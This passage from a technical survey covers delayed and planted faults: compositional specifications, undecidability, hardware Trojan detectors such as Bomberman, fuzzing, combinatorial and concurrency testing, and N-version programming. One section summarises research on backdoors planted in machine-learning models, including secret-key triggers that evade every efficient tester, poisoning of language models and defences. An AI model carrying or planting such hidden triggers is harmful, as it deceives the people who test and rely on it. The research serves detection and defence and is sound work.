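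Some properties belong only to the whole system. Pretschner and Gregor give the example of cruise control that reacts when the car ahead brakes. If each car brakes slightly harder than the one in front, a small slowdown grows along the line until it becomes a traffic jam. Many cruise control systems on the market do this, and testing one car cannot reveal it.

In *Risks Relating to System Compositions*, a column in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Peter Neumann concludes that if the properties of modules do not combine predictably, the results of analysing them probably don't either, and a certificate for each part is weak evidence about the whole. He adds that specifications are "always inherently incomplete". In a later column on whole systems for the same magazine, he describes complete assurance as a long-term goal that nobody will fully reach, though he thinks carefully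 layered designs and formal proofs are worth pursuing for new critical systems.

### When specifications do combine

Proofs about individual modules carry over to the whole system under certain conditions, which Abadi and Lamport (1993) set out to find in *Composing Specifications*. They describe each module as guaranteeing a property M as long as its environment satisfies an assumption E. But each module is part of the others' environment. Module C meets its guarantee if D does, and D meets its guarantee if C does, so it is circular to argue from this that both will.

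Sometimes the circular argument works anyway. In *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), Abadi and Lamport consider two processes, C and D, whose outputs both start at 0. Each process repeatedly copies the other's output to its own. Suppose each process guarantees that its output is always 0, assuming the other's is always 0. Both outputs do stay at 0, so the argument works. Now suppose each process guarantees that its output will eventually be 1, assuming the other's eventually is. The processes satisfy these specifications too, because each would copy a 1 if it received one. But neither ever receives a 1, so both outputs stay at 0 forever and the circular argument fails.

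The difference is that an "always" guarantee can break only at a particular moment, while an "eventually" guarantee has no such moment. With "always" guarantees, whichever process broke its guarantee first would do so while the other was still keeping its own, which the specification forbids. Computer scientists call a claim that something bad never happens a safety property, and a claim that something good eventually happens a liveness property. Abadi and Lamport proved that, under some technical conditions, the circular argument is valid if all the assumptions are safety properties, even if the guarantees include liveness properties.

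They later tightened their definition of a specification. A note on *Conjoining Specifications* explains that the original form allowed a module to break its guarantee first, provided that its environment broke the assumption later. For example, a module could break its guarantee on day 1 and still meet its specification if its neighbour broke the assumption on day 50. The new version requires the guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption.

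The theorem is useful for delayed faults because it has no time limit, so "never" covers the tenth year as well as the first day. In the timer example, module B depends on the assumption that the count never falls, which is a safety property. According to module A's manual, the count returns to zero. Anyone who compares the two statements can see that A does not provide what B needs, without running anything for 50 days. The contract method relies on this comparison. However, somebody has to write the assumption down, and B's author did not realise they were making one.

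The distinction also gives testers a reason to put time limits in requirements. No test can disprove "B eventually resends a lost request", because B might still resend it after the test ends. Adding a limit, as in "B resends a lost request within six seconds", makes the requirement a safety property, which a test can disprove.

### What no general method can decide

Comparing two statements worked for one pair of modules, but no tool can do the same for every program. Rice (1953) proved this in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. The result covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as never giving a wrong answer. No method can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether it has such a property.

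*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example of a program whose safety depends on an open problem in mathematics. The program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one, so it is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. A programmer can likewise put any computation before a forbidden action, so that the action happens only if the computation finishes. A tool that judged all these programs correctly could tell whether any computation ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can do that. Pérez-Acle stresses that watching a program for long enough will catch any forbidden action it takes, but can't prove that the program will never take one.

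Rice's theorem applies to methods that must work for every program, so many narrower methods remain possible. Rice noted that special methods would exist for particular functions. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) lists several practical approaches, each with a limitation. Testing cannot provide certainty, assisted proof needs a person's help, and some model checkers need a description with a finite number of states. Conservative analysis, which examines the code without running it, rejects some harmless programs to avoid passing a harmful one. A manufacturer can tolerate these rejections because it can rewrite a module until the tool accepts it.

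Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to a real device, because the device has finite memory and a tester could in principle check all its states. Pérez-Acle shows that this helps little in the worst case. A checker can always determine whether a program misbehaves within a fixed number of steps, but any checker that is always right must, for some programs, do nearly as much work as running them for all those steps. For such a program, confirming ten years of safe operation takes about ten years' worth of computing.

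### Triggers that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a saboteur can build some machine-learning models that defeat every practical tester. This result does not follow from Rice's theorem. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application, such as to the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. On ordinary applications, the model is as accurate as one without the backdoor.

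One of their results applies to any model that sorts inputs into classes, and to a tester who can only feed in inputs and see the answers. Without the key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. A tester is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. This result assumes that digital signatures are secure. In a stronger result, even a tester who can see the whole model and its training data cannot tell it from an unaltered one. It applies only to certain simple kinds of model, including neural networks with one hidden layer. Depending on the kind, it assumes that no efficient method can solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or find a hidden cluster in a random network. Most cryptographers believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

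These triggers are inputs rather than dates or running times, but an attacker can still wait ten years before using one, and the model will pass every test in the meantime. The 64-bit trigger described earlier was hard to hit by chance but easy to spot in the code. Under the stronger result, neither testing nor inspecting the model helps to find the trigger.

The result does not cover every way of planting a trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on training examples. If training on those labels teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn to recognise it too. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no trigger that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.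 But the defender first has to obtain examples that set off the trigger, which may be the hardest part. Kaneko's proof also does not show how to detect that a trigger exists.

A defender may be able to remove a trigger without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Their example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. Suppose n is 100 and a user wants 20 + 30. The user picks a random number, say 77, and has the program calculate 20 + 77 = 97, then 30 − 77 = 53, and finally 97 + 53 = 50, all modulo 100. The program never adds 20 and 30 directly, so a fault in that sum can't affect the answer. Any of the three steps might hit a different fault, so the user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the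 most common answer.

This works because addition has a regular structure that lets the user rebuild one answer from others. The theorems for machine learning similarly require the true relationship between inputs and answers to be close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The model may have been tampered with, as long as it is accurate on average, which ordinary testing can check. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models. The 2022 paper had already examined a simpler defence, which adds random noise to each input. That defence works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows about the noise can plan around it.

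### How much of the state space matters

Most of the states in these counts never occur, or make no difference if they do. Engineers design systems to follow a few regular patterns, and programs treat large ranges of values alike. Module B's register can hold more than four billion values, but its guard checks only whether the new reading is smaller than the stored one. A tester who knew this could cover the guard with two or three tests. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the hard cases were rare unless someone constructed them deliberately. Random programs are not much like engineered software, but studies of recorded software failures also suggest this, since most failures need only a few conditions to coincide.

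This is a good argument about ordinary accidental faults, and it helps explain why testing works as well as it does. It relies on testers sorting states into groups that behave alike and trying a few from each. With a delayed fault, the mistake is usually in the sorting. A team that tests for three days assumes that day 50 belongs in the same group as day 3, and nothing in those three days contradicts that assumption.

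The argument also assumes that the system will keep to the states it uses now. Before the soup company added the resend button, no user could reach the state in which a throwaway address received a confirmation email, so it was reasonable not to test that state. The button made it reachable, but the old tests still passed because they didn't cover it.

Confining normal use to a small, regular part of the state space gives little protection against a planted fault, because it leaves a saboteur more states in which to hide a trigger.

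## Hardware experiments: finding delayed triggers planted in chip designs

Theory shows that tests can miss a planted trigger, but it doesn't show how often a detector will find one. Researchers can measure this by planting triggers themselves, because they then know where the triggers are and can count hits, misses and false alarms.

Chip design suits such experiments and badly needs good detectors. *Bomberman* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that a typical system-on-chip, a single chip that holds most of a computer, contains over 90 ready-made design blocks. Chip makers buy many of these blocks from other companies. A flaw in any block is hard to correct after the chip is made, because there is no general way to patch hardware. The only complete remedy for the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws was a new chip.

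Engineers describe a chip in RTL code, which defines the chip's registers (small stores that each hold one number) and how their values change from one clock cycle to the next. Software converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. Most of the detectors below examine the RTL or the netlist before manufacturing.

A hardware Trojan has a payload, the circuit that does the damage, and usually a trigger that keeps the payload switched off until some condition holds. A time-based trigger gets closer to firing the longer the chip runs without a reset. A data-based trigger fires when it receives a chosen value or sequence of values. A timer has to keep changing while the payload is off, so someone watching the right register can see it change long before the payload switches on.

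### Searching for rarely used circuitry

A trigger also needs a circuit that checks whether its firing condition holds, and ordinary tests never meet that condition. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (Nahiyan, Sadi and colleagues, 2018) summarises three early detectors, which look for circuitry that seems to do nothing. UCI runs the design in a simulator and flags the parts that the tests never use. VeriTrust also relies on simulation, but flags individual inputs that never affect the circuit they feed. FANCI estimates, without running the design, how often each input to a piece of logic could change the output, and flags the inputs with the least influence.

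For example, a timer might use a comparator that outputs 1 only when a 32-bit count equals one chosen number. Flipping a single bit of the count changes the output only if the other 31 bits already match, which happens for about one count in two billion. In an adder, flipping any input bit changes the sum. FANCI could therefore flag the comparator without anyone waiting for the count to reach the chosen number. Later researchers found gaps in all three detectors.

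Bounded model checking searches for harmful behaviour under every possible input, but only for a limited number of clock cycles, so it misses a trigger that fires later. Nahiyan and colleagues showed this with a benchmark Trojan in an encryption circuit. A commercial tool easily found the original Trojan but missed it after they added a delay of 2²⁰ cycles, about a hundredth of a second at 100 MHz.

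### Bomberman's two rules

Trippel and colleagues built a detector, Bomberman, that looks only for time-based triggers. They define such a trigger by two properties of its stored value while it is dormant:

1. It never repeats a value unless the system resets.
2. It never goes through all its possible values without firing.

The first property holds because a timer that went back to an earlier value would not be getting steadily closer to firing. The second holds because a register that has taken every value without causing harm cannot be a timer for a payload. Neither property depends on the size or timing of the steps, so the definition covers irregular timers as well as simple counters.

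Bomberman turns these properties into a procedure:

1. List every register in the design, and every group of registers that feed the same piece of logic.
2. Mark all of them as suspicious.
3. Run tests in a simulator and record the values that each register or group takes.
4. Clear any that goes back to an earlier value, or that goes through all 2ⁿ values its n bits can hold.
5. Give the rest to engineers to inspect.

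Bomberman checks groups of registers because a timer can be spread over several registers that each repeat quickly but take much longer to repeat together, like the two counters in the earlier buffer example. A large design has too many possible groups to check them all, so Bomberman follows the wiring and checks only groups of connected registers.

A small example shows why the tests need to repeat. A design has two 4-bit registers, each able to hold one of 16 values. One stores the latest input, and the other is a planted timer that goes up by 1 at every step and fires at 12. The tester enters four numbers, then enters the same four again without a reset.

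| Step | Input | Data register | Timer | Still suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | Both |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 2 | Both |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Both |
| 4 | 14 | 14 | 4 | Both |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Timer only |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | 6 | Timer only |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 7 | Timer only |
| 8 | 14 | 14 | 8 | Timer only |

After four steps, the two registers are indistinguishable because each has taken four different values. At step 5, the data register returns to the value 5, so Bomberman removes it from the list of suspicious registers. The timer is still on the list at step 8, four steps before it would fire.

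Most ordinary registers depend on what enters the chip, so repeating the inputs repeats their values. The timer depends on the time since the last reset, so it keeps counting when the inputs repeat. If the tester reset the design after step 4, the timer would go through 1, 2, 3 and 4 again, and the test could not distinguish it from the data register.

The second rule removes small, harmless counters from the list. If the 4-bit timer were harmless, it would soon go through all 16 values and be removed. A large harmless counter stays on the list because no practical test can take it through its whole range.

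This could also help with accidental faults, although Trippel and colleagues did not study them. In the earlier example of the clock and the resending module, neither A's 32-bit register nor B's stored time repeats a value or completes its range during a three-day test. The same two rules would therefore leave both on the list, which would give an engineer a reason to check what happens when the count reaches its maximum. The engineer would have that reason more than six weeks before the failure.

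### Results on four designs

Trippel and colleagues planted six types of timer in each of four open-source designs: an AES encryption accelerator, a serial-port controller (UART), a RISC-V processor and the OR1200 processor. Four types keep the count in a single register, and differ in whether it changes by equal steps and whether it changes at regular intervals. The other two spread the count over several registers.

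Each simulation lasted less than a million clock cycles. Bomberman flagged all 24 planted timers, with a false-positive rate below 1.2%.

| Design | Items flagged | Planted timers | Harmless counters | Values that never changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES accelerator | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| UART | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| RISC-V processor | 19 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| OR1200 processor | 9 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The AES run shows the effect of repetition on a real design. The team first ran 75 random encryptions. The 8-bit registers went through all their values, but many 32-bit and 128-bit registers stayed on the list. Running the same 75 encryptions again made those registers repeat their values, and after about 1,200 cycles only the six timers remained on the list.

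On the RISC-V processor, 13 of the 19 flagged items were harmless. Three were timeout and performance counters. The other ten kept one value throughout the tests, mostly because they belonged to features the tests did not use. The false-positive rate is low because it divides these 13 by the total number of harmless registers and groups that Bomberman checked, but about two-thirds of the flagged items an engineer would review were false alarms.

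Thirteen items are easy enough to check by hand. The four designs averaged four false alarms each, so a chip with 90 similar blocks might produce about 360, which would be a lot of work to check but possible. Trippel and colleagues note in a conference poster that keeping the number down also takes manual effort, because engineers have to adjust the tests until harmless registers repeat. For the OR1200, they wrote an extra program to exercise settings that the standard tests missed.

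The result is useful for delayed faults because the simulations are short. At 100 MHz, a million cycles last a hundredth of a second. A 64-bit timer running at that speed could wait up to 5,800 years before firing, and Bomberman could flag it as quickly as one that waits a minute. In the earlier statistical calculations, a clean test was evidence only about the ages the system had reached. Bomberman avoids that limit because it looks for the timer instead of waiting for the failure.

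### What "no false negatives" covers

Trippel and colleagues write that Bomberman cannot produce false negatives. Every register starts on the list and is removed only if it breaks one of the two rules, so a trigger that fits the definition stays on the list. The same team planted the timers and wrote the detector, so Bomberman finding all 24 is better evidence that the program works as designed than that the definition covers every timer an attacker might build.

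The guarantee does not cover data-based triggers, which by definition include any trigger that repeats a value. It also does not cover triggers that keep their state in analogue form, such as a slowly building electric charge, because RTL does not describe analogue state. It covers later changes to the physical layout only if engineers first reconstruct a netlist from that layout.

The method also depends on people. Ruling out a register because it has gone through all its values is safe only if testers would have noticed the payload acting, an assumption Trippel and colleagues state. The studies of hidden corruption described earlier give reason to doubt that testers always would. An engineer must also examine each flagged register to determine whether it is a planted timer or a legitimate performance counter.

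Bomberman deliberately targets only timer-based triggers. An attacker who cannot use a timer has to use a data-based trigger, and then needs a way to get the right data to the chip once it is in service. Trippel and colleagues argue that well-hidden data-based triggers also need more circuitry, which makes them easier to detect by measuring the finished chip. Bomberman needs only the design code and a simulator, so it would work the same way on a block written by an AI model.

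### Disabling triggers without finding them

Waksman and Sethumadhavan proposed a different defence, which stops triggers from firing while the chip runs, so nobody has to find them. Trippel and colleagues describe two of the techniques from that proposal.

Scrambling the data that passes between trusted and untrusted parts of a chip protects against data-based triggers. For example, an untrusted memory block can store scrambled numbers just as well as plain ones, if a trusted circuit unscrambles them on the way out. If the scrambling is random, an attacker who sends the trigger value cannot control what the memory block receives. The random numbers in the earlier masked addition worked similarly. Blocks that calculate are harder to protect, because scrambled inputs usually give wrong answers.

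The proposed defense against timers is to cut the power at regular intervals. Engineers first verify that the chip works correctly for a fixed period after start-up, then always restart it before that period ends. An ordinary timer therefore never runs past the period they have checked. In the earlier example, a monthly restart hid module A's fault by luck, whereas here the engineers choose the interval based on what they have verified.

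The interval between restarts may have to be very short. Trippel and colleagues put a typical verification simulation at millions of cycles. Five million cycles last a twentieth of a second at 100 MHz, so a chip verified only that far would have to restart 20 times a second. Formal verification could justify a longer interval for some designs. But Trippel and colleagues report that restarting fails against timers with irregular steps, because engineers cannot practically verify a design whose timing varies from run to run. Such a timer could stay dormant throughout verification but reach its firing value sooner in service.

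### Recent detectors and their benchmarks

Many detectors published in 2025 and 2026 use machine learning, and some have reported scores that are almost perfect. A common measure is F1, which combines the share of Trojans found with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1. High scores mean less if the test circuits are similar to the ones used for training.

Many studies use Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with planted Trojans. It often includes several versions of the same host circuit with different Trojans. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, measured how much this repetition helps a detector. They used 16 netlists from five host circuits, containing 49,124 gates, 340 of them in Trojans. In the four hosts with more than one version, all but two of the 46,628 harmless gates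 shared a name with a gate in another version.

They kept the detectors the same and changed only which gates went into training. Both methods in the table, random forest and XGBoost, combine the results of many decision trees.

| Most similar material in training | Random forest, F1 | XGBoost, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Other gates from the same netlist | 0.914 | 0.946 |
| Other versions of the same host | 0.636 | 0.732 |
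| Only different hosts | 0.460 | 0.464 |

The last row matches the situation of a chip maker checking a new supplier's block. There, XGBoost found 55% of the Trojan gates and wrongly flagged 0.74% of the harmless ones. In a design with 10,000 gates, including 69 from a Trojan (the average share in this collection), it would raise about 38 correct alarms and 73 false ones. That could still be useful, since an engineer needs only a few correct alarms to discover a Trojan. Xiao and colleagues caution that five host circuits are too few for general conclusions, and that they did not test industrial designs.

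Detection is much easier when the detector's makers know what to look for. In a 2025 contest, Cadence, which makes chip-design software, asked teams to find ten known types of Trojan in netlists. Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu (2026), in *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans*, hand-wrote rules describing the typical wiring of each type. On designs with Trojans, the rules scored an average of 2.957 out of 3 and beat a language model trained on the contest's labelled examples. The rules processed all 60 hidden test cases in under a minute. The contest varied details such as constants and signal widths, but it included no unknown types of Trojan. Attackers can also adapt to a detector. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports an automated system whose Trojans evaded one class of machine-learning detector 83% of the time.

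Language models can also read RTL directly. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used models trained on hardware code to classify designs and reached an F1 of 0.99. GPT-4o, a general model, scored 0.96 when asked whether a design contained a Trojan. These scores are high partly because about 80% of the designs contained Trojans, so a program that answered "Trojan" every time would have scored 0.89.

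The best TrojanLoC results imply that it wrongly flagged about 4% of clean designs. At that rate, a chip with 90 clean blocks would produce three or four false alarms. The benchmark's designs were also much simpler than most commercial blocks. The team started with about 4,000 single-module designs and had GPT-4.1 write four Trojans for each. They used 80% of the dataset for training and 20% for testing, and do not mention keeping all versions of a design in the same set. If they did not, the detector may have had the same advantage as in the first rows of the table above.

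Benchmarks also differ from real chips in size. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026), in *ADVERSARIAL*, tested a method that needs no labelled Trojans and ranks the nodes of a circuit by how unusual their connections are. On six larger designs, the top 10% of the ranking contained 90% of the Trojan nodes, but the largest design has 9.87 million nodes, so its top 10% is nearly a million. On two smaller Trust-Hub circuits with memory, the top 10% contained only 10% and 12% of the Trojan nodes, about what a random choice would give. The Trust-Hub circuits also lack the built-in test circuitry found in real chips. This circuitry is rarely active and can resemble a trigger, and Popryho and colleagues recommend removing it before the analysis.

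The delays in benchmark Trojans can be very short. *TROJAN-GUARD* (2025) plants a counter that goes up when a processor executes certain instructions and triggers the Trojan once the count passes 100. An ordinary test program could easily reach that number, so this Trojan is a poor model of a fault that stays hidden through years of use. The short delay matters less for detectors that examine a circuit's structure, because a timer with a much longer delay needs only a few more bits and a larger constant. In the largest design that Popryho and colleagues tested, the counter-based triggers formed a group well away from the ordinary circuitry.

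A buyer who has only a finished processor cannot inspect its structure. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) tries to set off triggers by running programs on the processor. It identifies rare internal events in an open-source processor, such as a failed memory access, and uses a language model to write programs that cause them. It then runs the programs on other processors, since similar processors share many of these events. The programs caused 253 of the 304 rarest events in one processor and 86 of 101 in another. In the first, they also set off between 60% and nearly 100% of the tested combinations of events, depending on the part of the processor.

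Both processors were open-source designs, so the researchers could look inside them to count events. They counted an event as a success because a Trojan might use it as a trigger. The programs did worst in the part of the processor that fetches instructions, where some events need large, varied programs and long runs. Causing more events does not make a timer run faster. Bomberman needs the design code, so a buyer who suspects a long timer in a finished chip cannot use it either, and can only run long tests or restart the chip regularly.

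## Software experiments: how well test methods find rare and late failures

Software is much easier than hardware to test in bulk. A tester can run a program millions of times, change the order of events inside it, or replace its clock. Researchers have measured how well several of these methods find rare faults, and their results help show which methods could find late ones.

### Fuzzing and the cost of the next discovery

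Fuzzing is automated testing with generated inputs. A program called a fuzzer produces the inputs, often by making random changes to old ones, and usually reports a problem when the software being tested crashes. Google began fuzzing continuously on more than 25,000 machines in 2016, and by 2020 it had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser this way.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how much more computing power it takes to find more crashes and reach more code. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using over four years of processor time, and recorded when each run caused a crash or reached new code. To estimate the effect of extra machines, they divided the recorded times by the number of machines. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly, so real machines would do worse.

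Adding machines greatly reduced the time needed to find the same faults. One machine took 5 hours and 55 minutes to make 166 test runs crash, and 512 machines would take less than a minute. Extra machines helped much less with finding new faults, since each doubling of their number added only about the same number of discoveries, and sometimes fewer. On Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

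Böhme and Falk explain this by supposing that a program has a few faults that are easy to hit and many that are very hard to hit. If fault i has probability pᵢ of appearing on each random input, the expected number of faults found after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose the most frequent fault appears on one input in 1,000, and each further fault is half as likely as the one before. A million inputs will find about ten faults, but finding another ten will take about a billion inputs. The pattern would not hold if all faults were equally likely, but the measurements fit it well.

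A fault that appears only after a program has run for a long time is even harder to find, because its probability in an ordinary fuzzing run is zero. For their largest set of tests, Böhme and Falk chose programs that could process more than 1,000 inputs a second. Many fuzzers start a fresh copy of the program for each input, so each copy runs for a few milliseconds at most, and adding machines does not make any copy run longer.

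Fuzzing can reach such a fault if the tester makes the clock reading part of the input. In the earlier example of the clock and the resending module, a fuzzer that supplied module B with clock readings would soon send a large one followed by small ones. B would then stop resending without crashing, so the tester would also need a check that B resends on time.

### Testing combinations of a few conditions

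Random inputs are a poor way to search for failures if most failures have simple causes. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) studied 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA data system. They counted how many conditions had to hold at once to cause each failure, and compared the results with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. Most failures needed only one condition, and none needed more than six. NIST, the American standards institute where Kuhn works, gives the same maximum of six for thousands of failure reports in *Our Research Program*.

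*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a medical device that failed when the altitude setting was 0 metres and the flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute. Testing every pair of settings would find this fault, which testing each setting separately could miss.

Combination testing can cover every pair of values with few tests. A device with 20 settings and ten possible values for each has 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to try. But each test sets all 20 at once, so it covers 190 pairs. There are 19,000 pairs in total, so 100 tests could cover them if no test repeated a pair. One existing tool needs 180 tests. Covering every combination of four values takes at least 10,000 tests, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate about 20,000 in practice.

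This is the best experimental argument for optimism about testing, but the records behind it are incomplete. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls gave enough information to count the conditions that had to combine to cause the failure, and the failures that nobody could explain may well have been the complicated ones. The records also leave out any fault that has never caused a failure. Kuhn and colleagues also cite a study of planning software for the Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Testing all pairs of inputs found over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of the bugs in the interfaces and the planning engine, and interface bugs matter most in a composed system.

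Kuhn and colleagues expected failures in released products to depend on more conditions than failures during development, because testing should have removed the simple ones. They found the opposite in the products they compared, so a fault that survives until release isn't necessarily complicated.

The fault in module B, for example, needs only two conditions: the clock register has returned to zero, and the link has lost a reply. Testing all pairs would find it if testers included the system's age among the things they vary. They usually don't, because they list inputs and settings, which they can change immediately, whereas ageing a system takes time. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for real-time software and other software that depends on sequences of events.

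If the counter starts near its limit, as it does in Microsoft's debug builds of Windows, a short test can reach that limit. Testers can treat the starting value as one more setting. This adds few tests, because the number needed grows only logarithmically with the number of settings.

The six-condition limit applies to accidental faults. A saboteur can easily exceed it with a trigger that fires only on one particular 64-bit number, because all 64 bits must match.

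### Controlling the order of events

Some failures depend on the order of events inside a program, even when the inputs stay the same. Many programs have several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time and share memory. The operating system decides which thread runs next, and a fault may cause a failure in only a few of the possible orders. With n threads and k steps in total, roughly nᵏ orders are possible.

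Testers traditionally use stress testing, running the program under heavy load for days or weeks in the hope that its threads will run in an order that triggers a fault. *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) introduced an alternative called probabilistic concurrency testing. It relies on a fault's depth, d, the smallest number of ordering rules that guarantee the failure. If a program fails whenever thread 2 uses an object before thread 1 has created it, one rule is enough and the depth is 1. A typical deadlock, in which two threads each hold a lock that the other needs, has depth 2.

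The method takes control of the order and makes a few random choices:

1. Give each thread a random priority.
2. Choose d − 1 of the k steps at random. When a thread reaches one of them, drop it to a very low priority.
3. At every step, run the highest-priority thread that isn't waiting for something.

Burckhardt and colleagues proved that each run finds a given fault of depth d with a probability of at least 1/(n kᵈ⁻¹).

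The method was tested on Pbzip2, a program that compresses and decompresses files using several threads. When the program finishes, its main thread deletes a lock and then exits. The program crashes if the thread that writes the file tries to release the lock between these two steps. This fault has depth 2, and the test had 4 threads and 1,981 relevant steps. The writing thread has a 1 in 4 chance of getting the lowest starting priority, which delays it enough. The main thread must then lose its priority at exactly the right step, which has a 1 in 1,981 chance. The guaranteed chance of finding the fault is therefore 1 in 7,924 per run, and about 24,000 runs would raise it to 95%.

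Burckhardt and colleagues ran each method a million times on each program. The actual result was much better, as the table shows for four of the programs.

| Program | Stress testing found the fault | Guarantee for the new method | New method found the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes (physics simulation) | 0.74% of runs | 50% | 49% |
| Pbzip2 | Never | 0.01% | 70% |
| Work-stealing queue | Never | 0.03% | 0.2% |
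| Dryad (data processing) | Never | 0.002% | 16% |

The guarantee is for the worst case, but most faults can occur in several ways or at several moments. The tool did especially well on Pbzip2 because it always delays the main thread's exit, which leaves only one ordering rule to satisfy. The result for Barnes is just below the guarantee because the tool sometimes adjusts priorities to keep threads from waiting forever. The method also found a previously unknown bug in both Firefox and Internet Explorer, one in each.

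Burckhardt and colleagues delayed the program's exit because some faults took effect well after the bad ordering, and their tool missed these when the program ended too soon. Extending the run by a moment was enough for their programs, but it wouldn't be enough for a counter that takes 50 days to overflow. The guarantee covers only failures that can occur within the run, with the inputs the tester has supplied.

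Longer runs also weaken the guarantee for faults of depth 2 or more, because k grows. In a 50-day run, two threads that together take 1,000 relevant steps a second would take about 4.3 billion steps, and the guarantee for a fault of depth 2 would be about one in 8.6 billion per run. The guarantee for a fault of depth 1 would stay at one in two, since it does not depend on k.

Even when events do occur in a bad order, the outputs may look normal. *Debugging in an Asynchronous World*, published in ACM Queue, describes a service that keeps data synchronised between several machines. If the service wrongly treated itself as up to date after receiving the same data three times, users would see nothing unusual. To catch such errors before they become failures, the developers record the messages between components and check them against the sequences they expect.

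### Do separately written programs fail separately?

N-version programming is another way to deal with faults that testing misses. Separate teams write N versions of a program from one specification, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. Some engineers also proposed using a second version as the oracle, so that a test passes if both versions agree. The reliability claimed for both ideas depends on the versions rarely failing on the same input.

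In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

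The versions were individually very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the same cases. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 127 such cases. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

Many of the shared faults were mistakes in reasoning. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of all faults involved two or more versions.

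The experiment started a long dispute. The main critics were Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that the programs were developed casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the problem was too small. In their own study of six versions, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

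In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' earlier experiments, and that the study of six versions had never tested for independence. Counting identical faults is not enough to show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The most persuasive evidence in the reply is a separate NASA study, in which one of the critics took part. It ran 20 programs on 921,000 cases and also found that failures were not independent.

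The reply defends a narrow conclusion, and both studies suggest that voting still helps. In Knight and Leveson's data, a single version failed on about 700 cases per million on average, while a majority of the versions in a group of three failed on about 40 per million. If failures had been independent, the group figure would have been about one per million. In the NASA study, groups of three failed about 30 times less often than single versions. These figures are compatible with the conclusion of Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, that several versions are more reliable than one carefully made version. But the experiments also support the earlier warning against multiplying failure rates to claim extreme reliability. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment could justify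 assuming independence at that level.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about delayed faults, because the specification required each decision to depend only on the current radar data. Knight and Leveson estimated that a million cases represent about 20 years of use, since the radar would detect something unusual only about every ten minutes, but no version had to keep a counter or a clock running that long.

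Voting may give little protection against a fault in something that the versions share. If three versions read the same 32-bit clock, it reaches its limit for all of them in the same millisecond. If their programmers all assumed that the count never falls, all three versions will stop working and voting will not help. Starting them on different days wouldn't help either, unless each had its own clock.

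The question matters in practice again because extra versions now take little effort to produce. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, reports that people have begun using language models to write many versions of a program from one specification. Knight and Leveson's result is a good reason to measure how often such versions fail together before relying on a vote among them.

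### Months of simulated time

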